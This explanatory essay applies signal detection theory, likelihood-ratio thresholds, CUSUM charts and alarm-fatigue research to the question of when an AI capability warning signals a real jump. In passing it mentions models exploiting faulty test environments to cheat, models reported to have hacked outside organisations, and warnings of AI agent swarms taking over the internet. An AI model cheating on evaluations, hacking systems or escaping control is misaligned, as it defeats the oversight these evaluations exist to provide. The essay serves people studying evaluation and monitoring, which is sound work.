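# Telling real jumps in dangerous AI capability from routine warnings

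## What counts as a capability jump, and why routine warnings hide it

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is larger than the earlier trend and measurement error together would predict. Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their major models for abilities that could help someone do serious damage, and almost every major release now comes with a warning. Most of these warnings concern a model that is somewhat better than the one before it. Occasionally a model may be much better than anyone had reason to expect, and those are the cases safety teams and governments most need to hear about. But a warning about a jump can be worded exactly like a warning about ordinary improvement.

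### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists chemical and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy.

An evaluation is a test or set of tests meant to show what a model can do. Evaluators can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they use stand-ins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two. In one, the model, with supporting software, attempts activities an attacker would need to complete. In the other, called a human uplift trial, people attempt a difficult or dangerous task with the model's help, and evaluators measure how far they get.

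A capability threshold is a level or rate of capability, written down in advance, that obliges a developer to add safeguards or take other action. Thresholds are hard to define precisely. If the threshold is that a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a bioweapon, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives a more precise example, in which the model succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a computer network and does damage, such as wiping a server. It recommends agreeing on the number while designing the test. That seems right, if only because people who already know the score can choose a threshold that suits them.

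A kitchen smoke alarm illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a household cooks 1,000 dinners and four of them start a fire. The alarm sounds at three of the fires, and also at 50 of the 996 harmless dinners, when someone burns the toast. Each of those 50 is a false alarm, meaning an alarm that sounds when the condition it is meant to detect is absent. The fire that did not set off the alarm is a miss. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off the alarm (3 of 4, or 75%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that do not (946 of 996, or about 95%). The base rate is the share of all cases checked in which the condition occurs (4 of 1,000, or 0.4%).

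Those are good figures for an alarm, but only three of its 53 soundings meant a fire. Harmless dinners are so common that even a 5% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones. Capability jumps may be similarly rare, though nobody knows their base rate. Warnings about AI are also harder to check than a smoke alarm, since anyone can walk into the kitchen and look.

### Three shapes of change

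People use "jump" to mean at least three different things. In an invented example, a developer releases six models at regular intervals and gives each the same test, scored out of 100, with a capability threshold at 60.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing on trend | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Step above the trend | 40 | 45 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
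| Change of slope | 40 | 45 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

In the top row, every model gains 5 points and Model 5 reaches the threshold. The developer now has to act, but no jump has occurred, because a straight line through the first three scores would have predicted this result. In the middle row, Model 4 gains 15 points at once and then the old pace resumes, so a forecast from the old trend stays 10 points too low. In the bottom row, the gain per model doubles and stays doubled, so the same forecast is too low by 5 points, then 10, then 15.

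Suppose evaluators are testing Model 4, and the test's scores can be off by five points either way. They can detect the step, because it puts the score ten points above the forecast. The change of slope produces a score of 60 where the trend predicted 55, which is within the error. So they are more likely to overlook the change of slope on release day, even though it has larger long-run consequences.

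The same delay appears in *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments compared with human experts. The researchers tracked a score called the compute multiplier across successive leading models. For each release date with at least three models on either side, they fitted one line to the scores before it and another to those after, then placed the break where two lines improved most on the fit of a single line. The break fell in December 2025, with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the multiplier then doubled every 2.3 to 4.8 months. The trend also bent when the researchers plotted the multiplier against general capability instead of time, so a general speed-up in AI does not fully account for the break. Because the test needs three models on each side, it can detect a break only after later models have been released.

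*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses simulation to give a rough estimate of how long it takes to detect an acceleration in AI progress. The researchers generated artificial model scores, doubled the pace of progress at a known date, and checked when their method detected the change. It took about three months. Noise in the scores affected detection time more than any other factor they varied. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

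Some apparent jumps come from the scoring. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of such tasks, assuming the steps are independent. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Steady improvement on each step looks like a jump in finished tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. For someone worried about harm, finished tasks may be what matters, so a jump that is an artefact of the metric can still be a concern.

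### The stream of warnings

Worries about machines escaping control go back at least to Alan Turing in 1951, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The modern stream of companies warning about their own models can conveniently be dated from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and withheld the full version over concerns about malicious use. Academic language researchers reacted mostly with scorn, and some said the model was nothing special, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though that does not by itself make the warning false. Dario Amodei, who was among those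 credited on the 2019 announcement and now runs Anthropic, published an essay in January 2026 saying that "humanity needs to wake up", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Later that year he wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of "Mythos-class" models, named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organisations. On 12 September Amodei cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Eleven days later he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the UN Security Council, where Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

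### Where the noise comes from

Noise here means anything that produces warnings at about the same rate whether or not a jump has occurred. It has at least five sources, and they need different remedies.

Measurement error is the easiest to quantify. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models through the same 500 software-repair tasks ten times in each of several set-ups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of a given set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing had changed between runs. One model's score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Scores varied even at the setting that in theory removes randomness from a model's output. A typical standard deviation was around 1.5 points, which implies that two single runs of the same system will differ by three points or more about one time in six. Companies have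 announced progress based on smaller differences. Leading commercial models may show a different spread, but the remedy is still to run the test several times and report the range.

Repeating a test does not help when the test itself is faulty. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes test environments with errors that let a model cheat, and mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. The set-up around the model can matter far more than either, and can produce what looks like an enormous jump on a chart when the model has not changed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and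 it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Ordinary progress makes noise too, simply by being steady. On a rising trend, nearly every release is the most capable model yet, and a developer can say so truthfully each time. Every model after the first in the top row of the table would earn that headline. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes six years in which capability rose predictably with the computation and data that went into training, and concludes that institutions can plan for the trend. They can, as long as they don't take each point on the line for a departure from it. (The break in *TasteVal* does not contradict this much, since one skill can bend while the broad trend holds.)

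Developers also issue declarations as a precaution. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That is a weaker result than finding that the models do provide such help, but headlines rarely include this distinction.

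AI companies also have a financial motive to issue warnings. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke discussed the September warnings alongside the two companies' planned stock market listings and the approaching US midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told her that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that exist today, such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. The pause is the better reply, because the company gives something up by pausing. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, but it gives the company a reason to issue the warning whether or not it is true, so the warning alone shouldn't change anyone's view much.

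General commentary is the largest source by volume and probably the least informative. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) is a campaign group's response to what executives had said that week, and it adds no evidence about any model. Republished stories also inflate the volume, since a reader who counts headlines will count the same warnings twice. The Associated Press story of 14 September, for example, appeared on ABC News and again as ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), which included a passage on Altman's view that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

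### Three questions to ask of a warning

People tend to confuse three questions: whether something has changed, whether the change matters for harm, and whether anyone will respond. Answering one does little to answer the others.

Judging whether a capability has changed requires trends and error bars, and the absence of a warning is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an evaluation can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since better software or further training might bring the ability out. Developers hope to see milder "precursor" abilities first and treat those as a warning. But the dangerous ability could arrive at the same time as its precursor, or between two scheduled tests, leaving the developer no warning period.

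Harm depends on the level a model reaches and on what people can do with it, so a real jump can be harmless. A model that goes from 7 to 20 on the test in the table has broken from its trend but is still far below 60. The risk of harm can also rise without a real jump. GPT-4 Turbo reached 71% because of a new set-up, with no change in the model, but an attacker who copied that set-up would have gained a great deal.

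Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A long run of warnings makes waiting more tempting, partly because people who have heard many alarms that needed no action may respond more slowly to the next one, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Better measurement does not automatically fix this, because officials who recently heard similar warnings may be slow to act even when an evaluator is right about a jump and its danger.

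## What detection theory says about where to set an alarm

An evaluator who wants fewer false alarms can demand stronger evidence before warning anyone, but will then miss more real jumps. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off mathematically. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. The theory treats the quality of the evidence and the amount to require before acting as separate problems. People often argue about how much evidence to require when the problem is that the evidence is poor.

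### Two overlapping curves

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the problem with eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor picks a cut-off, say 30, and treats every eye at or above it as a possible case. A lower cut-off finds more glaucoma but also wrongly flags more people who don't have it. As long as the two ranges overlap, no cut-off can eliminate both missed cases and false alarms.

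For AI, the reading might be how many points a new model scores above the forecast from the earlier trend. Because of noise, readings scatter around zero for models that have not jumped and around some higher number for models that have. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scatter. If jumps average six points and the noise has a standard deviation of three, d′ is 2. With bell-shaped curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84% each. If the errors are independent, averaging four runs of the test halves the noise, which raises d′ to 4 and both figures to almost 98%.

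Moving the cut-off doesn't make an alarm better at telling real cases from false ones. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who orders further examinations whenever the chance of breast cancer exceeds 5%, and who catches 80 of every 100 cancers while wrongly flagging 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the radiologist acts at 2% instead, those figures rise to 95 and 50. The d′, which measures how well the radiologist distinguishes the two groups, is about 1.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so the radiologist is reading the images about equally well but acting on weaker evidence. Swets and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the reading improved. Six general radiologists judged 118 cases unaided, then judged them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false alarm rate of 20%, they went from finding 67% of the cancers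 to finding 80%. Alternatively, they could have kept finding 67% and cut the false alarm rate to 8%.

### Where the best cut-off lies

Some scores are stronger evidence of a jump than others. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times likelier that score is after a jump than without one. The alarm should sound when this ratio exceeds

(harmless cases ÷ real cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

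Here each cost means the loss compared with having decided correctly. Swets and colleagues credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. An appendix from the National Academies reaches the same result by considering a very small reduction in the cut-off, which makes the alarm flag a few more real cases and a few more harmless ones. It is worth lowering the cut-off until the loss avoided through fewer misses equals the loss added by more false alarms.

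Suppose 2% of new models are jumps, so there are 49 harmless models for every jump. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the alarm should sound only at scores that are at least 49 times as likely for a jump as for a harmless model. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to 1, which puts the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two groups.

How far the cut-off moves depends on d′. For bell-shaped curves of equal width, it lies ln(required ratio)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint, a result that *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives for the case where both errors count equally. When the evidence is weak, the best cut-off can be so extreme that nearly all models fall on the same side of it. Suppose a poor test has a d′ of 1 and jumps again make up 2% of cases. If the two errors are equally bad,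 the best cut-off catches fewer than one jump in 2,000, so the evaluators might as well not test. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off flags more than 99% of harmless models, so the developer might as well add safeguards to every model.

That second case resembles the position of the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would give serious help with biological weapons. Taking precautions with every model can be the right response to a bad test, but an alarm that sounds for nearly every model gives almost no information about any particular one.

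### Why most alarms from a good test can be false

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, and the smoke alarm calculation generalises easily. The real alarms are the base rate times the sensitivity. The false ones are the harmless share times the error rate on harmless cases. So

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

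With a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and a base rate of 2%, the probability that an alarm signals a real jump is 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28%. In 1,000 model releases there would be 20 jumps. The test would catch 19 of them and raise 49 false alarms. Nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false, even though the test is much better than most AI evaluations are likely to be.

These alarms are still informative, because each one raises the chance that a model is a real jump from 2% to 28%. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not to announce a discovery. Specificity would have to rise to about 98%, at the same sensitivity, for half the alarms to be real.

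The evaluator can also change the share of alarms that are real by moving the cut-off, without improving the test. The table shows the same test (d′ = 3.3) with the cut-off set where the rule recommends for different costs.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Jumps caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 harmless models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 86% |
| 49 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
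| 100 | 19 | 75 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 229 | 8% |

An evaluator in the top row would look far more reliable than one in the bottom row, though both have the same evidence and use it correctly. The share of warnings that come true is therefore a bad measure of an evaluator's competence, unless people also know how harmful the evaluator thinks a miss would be.

### Should justified warnings usually come to nothing?

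The AI researcher Katja Grace makes a similar argument about public warnings. A warning is worth giving even when a disaster is unlikely, because the disaster would be so much worse than the trouble of responding. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms for each wolf. Most justified warnings will not be followed by a disaster, so it makes little sense to treat a single unfulfilled one as a disgrace. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) had made much the same case with a boy who announces a 5% chance of a wolf and villagers who call him an alarmist when none appears.

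Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, treat the fable as a weather forecaster's problem. If responding costs C and an unprepared village loses L, the boy should shout whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds C/L. They value an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three sheep at $600, so he should shout at any probability above 10%, and as many as 90% of his shouts could be false. The arithmetic is right, but the villagers in the fable lost patience long before the tenth shout.

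But 99 false alarms for each real one is the maximum, because it applies only to the weakest warning still worth giving. An evaluator with good evidence will give many stronger ones. In the third row of the table, where a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator sounds the alarm even when the score implies only a 1% chance of a jump. Yet about one alarm in five is real, because most jumps produce scores well above the cut-off. Someone whose warnings almost never come true may be following Grace's rule with poor evidence, or may have no evidence at all.

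Grace's remedy is to score people's predictions and keep track records. For rare disasters this would take a very long time. If each warning had a 28% chance of being right, ten failures in a row would happen by bad luck only about 4% of the time, and people could reasonably start to doubt the source. If each had a 1% chance, even a hundred failures in a row would happen 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 to justify the same doubt. Heeded warnings confuse the record further, because a warning looks false when people act on it and prevent the disaster. It seems better to score forecasters on things that happen often, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test, and to use that record to help judge how much to trust them about rarer events.

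The best cut-off also depends on who bears the harm from each kind of error. Suppose a missed wolf harms the shepherd a hundred times as much as a false alarm does, but harms the neighbours who come running only ten times as much. An alarm with a one-in-twenty chance of being real is then worth raising but not worth answering. AI companies face a different mismatch. A company that delays a model because of a false alarm bears much of the loss itself, but a miss would mostly harm other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would set the cut-off too high. Issuing a warning without delaying the model would cost the company little, so the same reasoning gives it no reason to withhold one.

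Grace's rule also assumes that people keep responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith drop this assumption and let the share of people who respond fall as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the chance of a response equals the warning threshold, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the burden of responding is small. The best threshold then rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. If false alarms make people stop responding, a forecaster who follows the C/L rule may protect nobody.

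This does not mean that AI evaluators should wait for a probability of 60% before raising an alarm. When Roulston and Smith made confident forecasts rare and the audience very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut the expected cost by less than 5%, because such an audience responds only to near-certain forecasts, which are very rare. AI catastrophe looks more like that case than like ordinary bad weather. Roulston and Smith also concede that the relationship between thresholds and people's responses is poorly understood, and their 58% figure depends entirely on the form they assumed for that relationship.

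They would rather forecasters stated probabilities and let listeners decide, so that nobody has to guess how patient the public is. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) offers some support, citing earlier studies in which people given numerical risks made better decisions than people given only a best guess, though still not the best possible ones. Others can also score an evaluator's record if it contains probabilities such as "10%" rather than statements such as "we are concerned."

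### Adding up small surprises

All of this judges one score at a time, which is a poor way to catch a change of slope. The standard method for such cases is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of the surprises. Following the form in Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, and writing x for each month's gain,

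S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − k)

Each month the evaluator adds the latest gain to the total, subtracts the normal gain (the baseline) and a small allowance, k, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, h. The allowance pulls the total toward zero while gains stay normal. The reset stops a run of slow months from building up a deficit that would hide a later acceleration.

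An invented capability index normally gains 1.3 points a month, with noise of standard deviation 1. In month 4 the pace doubles to 2.6. The usual choice for k is half the change the evaluator wants to detect, or 0.65 here, so each month's gain counts only to the extent that it exceeds 1.95.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
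| Running total | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 4.55 |

An alarm with h = 2 sounds in month 7, the fourth month of the faster pace, and one with h = 4 sounds three months later, in month 10. Month 5 looked ordinary, so an evaluator who checked only that month would have found nothing.

Those delays are close to the average. In 1985 David Siegmund published an approximation for the average wait until an alarm, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts for its simplicity:

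average wait ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²), where b = h + 1.166

Here Δ is the average monthly drift of the total before any reset, in standard deviations. It is −0.65 before the change and +0.65 after it.

| Limit | Average wait for detection after the change | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 3.7 months | 66 months (5.5 years) |
| h = 4 | 6.8 months | 968 months (about 80 years) |

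Siegmund's approximation closely matches the results of exact methods. For k = 0.5 and h = 4, the software company SAS publishes numerically computed waits of 335 periods with no change and 8.38 periods after a change of one standard deviation. The formula gives 338 and 8.34. For h = 2, SAS reports 38.6 and 4.45, and the formula gives 39.1 and 4.42.

Adding up the surprises detects a change in pace much sooner than looking at each month separately. An evaluator who looked at months separately, and wanted a false alarm only every 80 years, would have to ignore any gain less than about 3.1 standard deviations above normal. After the pace doubled, it would take 27 months on average for a gain that large to appear, while the running total would raise an alarm in seven.

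The choice between the two limits again depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a false alarm. The lower limit catches a real change about three months sooner but raises about 15 times as many false alarms. If the pace really changed every five years or so, the lower limit would be better whenever a month's delay did more than roughly a quarter as much harm as a false alarm. The lower limit seems an easy choice if a false alarm leads to a week of extra testing, but the choice is much harder if the alarm halts a training run.

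### What the 80 years assume

The 80-year interval between false alarms assumes that the evaluator knows the baseline exactly. Suppose the evaluator estimated it from 12 months of data, which leaves a standard error of about 0.29 points, and got it too low by that amount. The normal pace would then look slightly fast every month, and false alarms would come about every 12 years. If the estimate was too high by the same amount, detecting the real change would take between ten and eleven months instead of seven. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) tabulates how much reference data a CUSUM needs before an alarm at a given false-alarm interval is possible. An AI index has few months of history, and if the trend changes occasionally, older data may describe a pace that no longer applies.

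Independence between errors matters about as much. If each error in the index lasts for two months instead of one, perhaps because the same faulty test stays in use, every surprise appears twice in a row. The alarm with h = 4 then behaves like one with h = 2 that is updated every two months, and a false alarm comes about every 11 years. Errors that last longer make false alarms even more frequent.

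A false alarm can also come long before the 80-year average. False alarms arrive more or less at random, so even when every assumption holds, there is about a 6% chance of one in the first five years.

The calculation further assumes that the tests register the new ability as soon as it appears. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when they may not. They take the highest level of danger that any test has demonstrated as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. A test cannot demonstrate an ability that the system lacks, so in their model there are no false alarms, and every error is an underestimate. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of having noticed that a system is past a threshold is

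1 − e^(−r × distance past the threshold)

where r is the sensitivity. At the moment of crossing, the chance is zero. With r at 0.1 per point, a system has to be seven points past the threshold before detection is as likely as not, and 30 points past it before the chance reaches 95%. Bova and colleagues measure this lag in units of progress, which is the sensible way to measure it. Faster progress shortens the wait in months, but the system is just as far past the line when someone notices.

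A gap in the tests lengthens the lag because r is zero inside the gap. Their simulations support spending on a mix of tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers that no system has yet reached. Evaluators who build only tests near the frontier track progress well until a system leaves the range of those tests. Their model omits the false positives that faulty scoring and leaked answers cause in real evaluations, so it probably understates the case for checking alarms before acting on them.

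### Checking many tests at once

Developers rarely rely on a single test. Suppose evaluators compare a new model with its forecast on 212 benchmarks and flag any score in the top 5% of what chance alone would produce. Even if the model has made no real jump, they should expect 212 × 0.05 = 10.6 flags, so a report listing 11 "statistically significant" surprises would be typical of such a model. If the benchmarks were independent, only about one such model in 50,000 would get no flags.

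The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5%. But it also makes each test less sensitive. A real improvement of three standard deviations on a single benchmark would raise a flag 91% of the time under the old rule, but only 31% of the time under the new one.

Benchmarks are also far from independent. The method behind the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, gives each model a single underlying ability and each benchmark its own difficulty and slope. If a forecast puts that ability slightly too low, scores on all the benchmarks will look slightly too high. This correlation leaves the average number of false flags at 10.6 but concentrates them in fewer models. If the errors on every pair of the 212 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, a typical model would get about two flags, and one model in twenty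 would get more than 50. One bad forecast could therefore produce 50 simultaneous flags, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a jump.

Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact. Evaluators can avoid this problem by combining the benchmarks into one index, preferably with more weight on the less noisy ones, and testing that index. (*a benchmark is a sensor* shows how to estimate the noise of each benchmark.) But an index can hide a narrow danger, because a model could become much better at one step in making a pathogen and hardly change an average of 212 scores. Evaluators probably need both a general index and a short list of dangerous capabilities that they choose before seeing any results.

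### Two alarms in sequence

A second test can remove most of the false alarms that a sensitive first test lets through. In the same example of 1,000 models with 20 jumps, evaluators could lower the good test's cut-off until it catches 99% of the jumps. Its specificity would fall to 83%, so it would flag about 20 real jumps and 167 harmless models. The evaluators would then give those 187 models a slower and more expensive test, such as a trial with human participants, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. About 19 real jumps and two false alarms would remain. Together, the two tests would catch 94% of the jumps, about the same share as the original test alone, but about 92% of their alarms would be real, compared with 28% for the original test.

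The screen needs the more lenient threshold for raising an alarm, because nobody looks again at a model that passes it. Giving both tests to every model and combining the results would be more accurate still, but testing in sequence takes 187 expensive trials instead of 1,000. It also allows a stronger response as the evidence grows. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds on the same probability, each with its own action. Many more false alarms are acceptable from a screen that triggers only further testing than from one that triggers a public warning.

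All this depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the 167 false alarms occurred because the answers had leaked into the models' training data, and the second test uses material from the same source. About 42 models then set off false alarms on both tests. Only about 30% of the final alarms are real, hardly better than with one test, but the evaluators believe the second test has confirmed them.

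*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the Epoch index and time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time) both showed an acceleration in 2024. It suggests that a shared measurement artefact may explain this, since people design benchmarks with current models in mind. This explanation is unconfirmed, but the possibility makes agreement between the two measures weaker evidence of a real acceleration. The same problem arises when the CUSUM is used with h = 2 as a screen and h = 4 as confirmation. Later months bring fresh noise, but a baseline that is too low will eventually set off both alarms.

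When two tests miss the same capability, the error is harder to notice because there is no alarm to investigate. If evaluators had tested GPT-4 Turbo's hacking twice with the original, weaker supporting software, the second test would have found the same poor performance and seemed to confirm the first result. A confirming test should use different supporting software, different tasks and preferably different people. Evaluators should also give it to a few of the models that the screen did not flag.

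## How people respond after many false alarms

Roulston and Smith had to guess how quickly people stop responding as false alarms accumulate, and the threshold they recommended depended on that guess. Other researchers have measured it. In the laboratory, people respond less as the share of false alarms rises. In hospitals the effect is weaker and less consistent, and studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether it exists. The harm from a fall in responses depends on which alarms people ignore as well as how many. A nurse who ignores 90% of alarms does no damage if the real ones are all in the other 10%.

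### Laboratory experiments

Researchers now use "cry-wolf effect" to mean the loss of trust in a source whose earlier warnings proved false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the classic experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would soon receive an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then threatened them again. Bodily signs of fear, such as changes in heart rate, were weaker the second time. Heart rate is hard to fake, so the second threat probably was less frightening. But someone can be less frightened by a warning and still heed it.

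In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to nearly all of them or nearly none. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites work by Tanner that describes the same habit in nurses, who respond to about 10% of alarms if they believe that 10% are reliable.

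Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are real, that a needless response does one unit of harm, and that a miss does ten. Responding to every alarm does 75 units of harm, and ignoring every alarm does 250. Matching here means responding to a random quarter of the alarms, which does about 206 units of harm because it still misses three quarters of the real ones. If people could pick out the real alarms, however, responding to a quarter of them would avoid both misses and needless responses.

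False alarms may also make people trust an alarm less when it is silent. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it doesn't. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid monitored another system for faults. Some students had an aid prone to false alarms, and others had one prone to misses. Misses mainly affected reliance, while false alarms affected both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. The sample was small, but if the result holds more widely, people may also stop believing an evaluator's reports that a model is safe after too many false alarms.

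LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, gave participants a choice closer to a policymaker's. Each night, participants decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and they faced a large penalty if they didn't and the roads froze. They had a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and the researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. That supports Roulston and Smith's preference for stating probabilities, at least where people make the same decision many times and see the outcome each time.

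Air traffic controllers have much more to go on than the people in these experiments, who had little except the alarms' overall reliability. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records of nearly 500 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, about 45% of which were false. Control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts with no response, but the researchers found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect, in which controllers there would ignore true alerts or respond to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they had seen the problem on their own screens.

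### What hospital monitors produce

A bedside monitor raises an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 patients in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. There were about 2.56 million alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false.

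Many of the true alarms did not matter either. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, set off 168 true alarms, but 93% of these episodes were too short to need treatment, leaving about 12 that did. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) gives the total number of alarms for this rhythm in the same study as 3,861. Researchers call an alarm "non-actionable" if it needs no response, whether it is false or merely unimportant. Across the 24 observational studies in the review, between 64% and more than 99% of alarms were non-actionable.

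Counts like these appear in almost every article on alarm fatigue, usually with the story of a patient whose heart slowed and stopped while alarms sounded, though no one on the unit could later recall hearing them. The counts show that nurses have good reason to discount alarms, but not that they do so or that patients are harmed as a result. Drew and colleagues did not measure how anyone responded to the alarms.

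### Measured delays

Nine of the studies in the review by Paine and colleagues recorded how nurses responded, but only two compared the response with the number of alarms. In one of these, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed nurses' responses to 710 low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach patients in the quarter with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those in the quarter with the fewest. Response time varied with the total number of alarms, but not detectably with the number of false ones. The delay looks more like a result of busyness than of lost trust, although nurses may also have learned which patients set off alarms all day without coming to harm.

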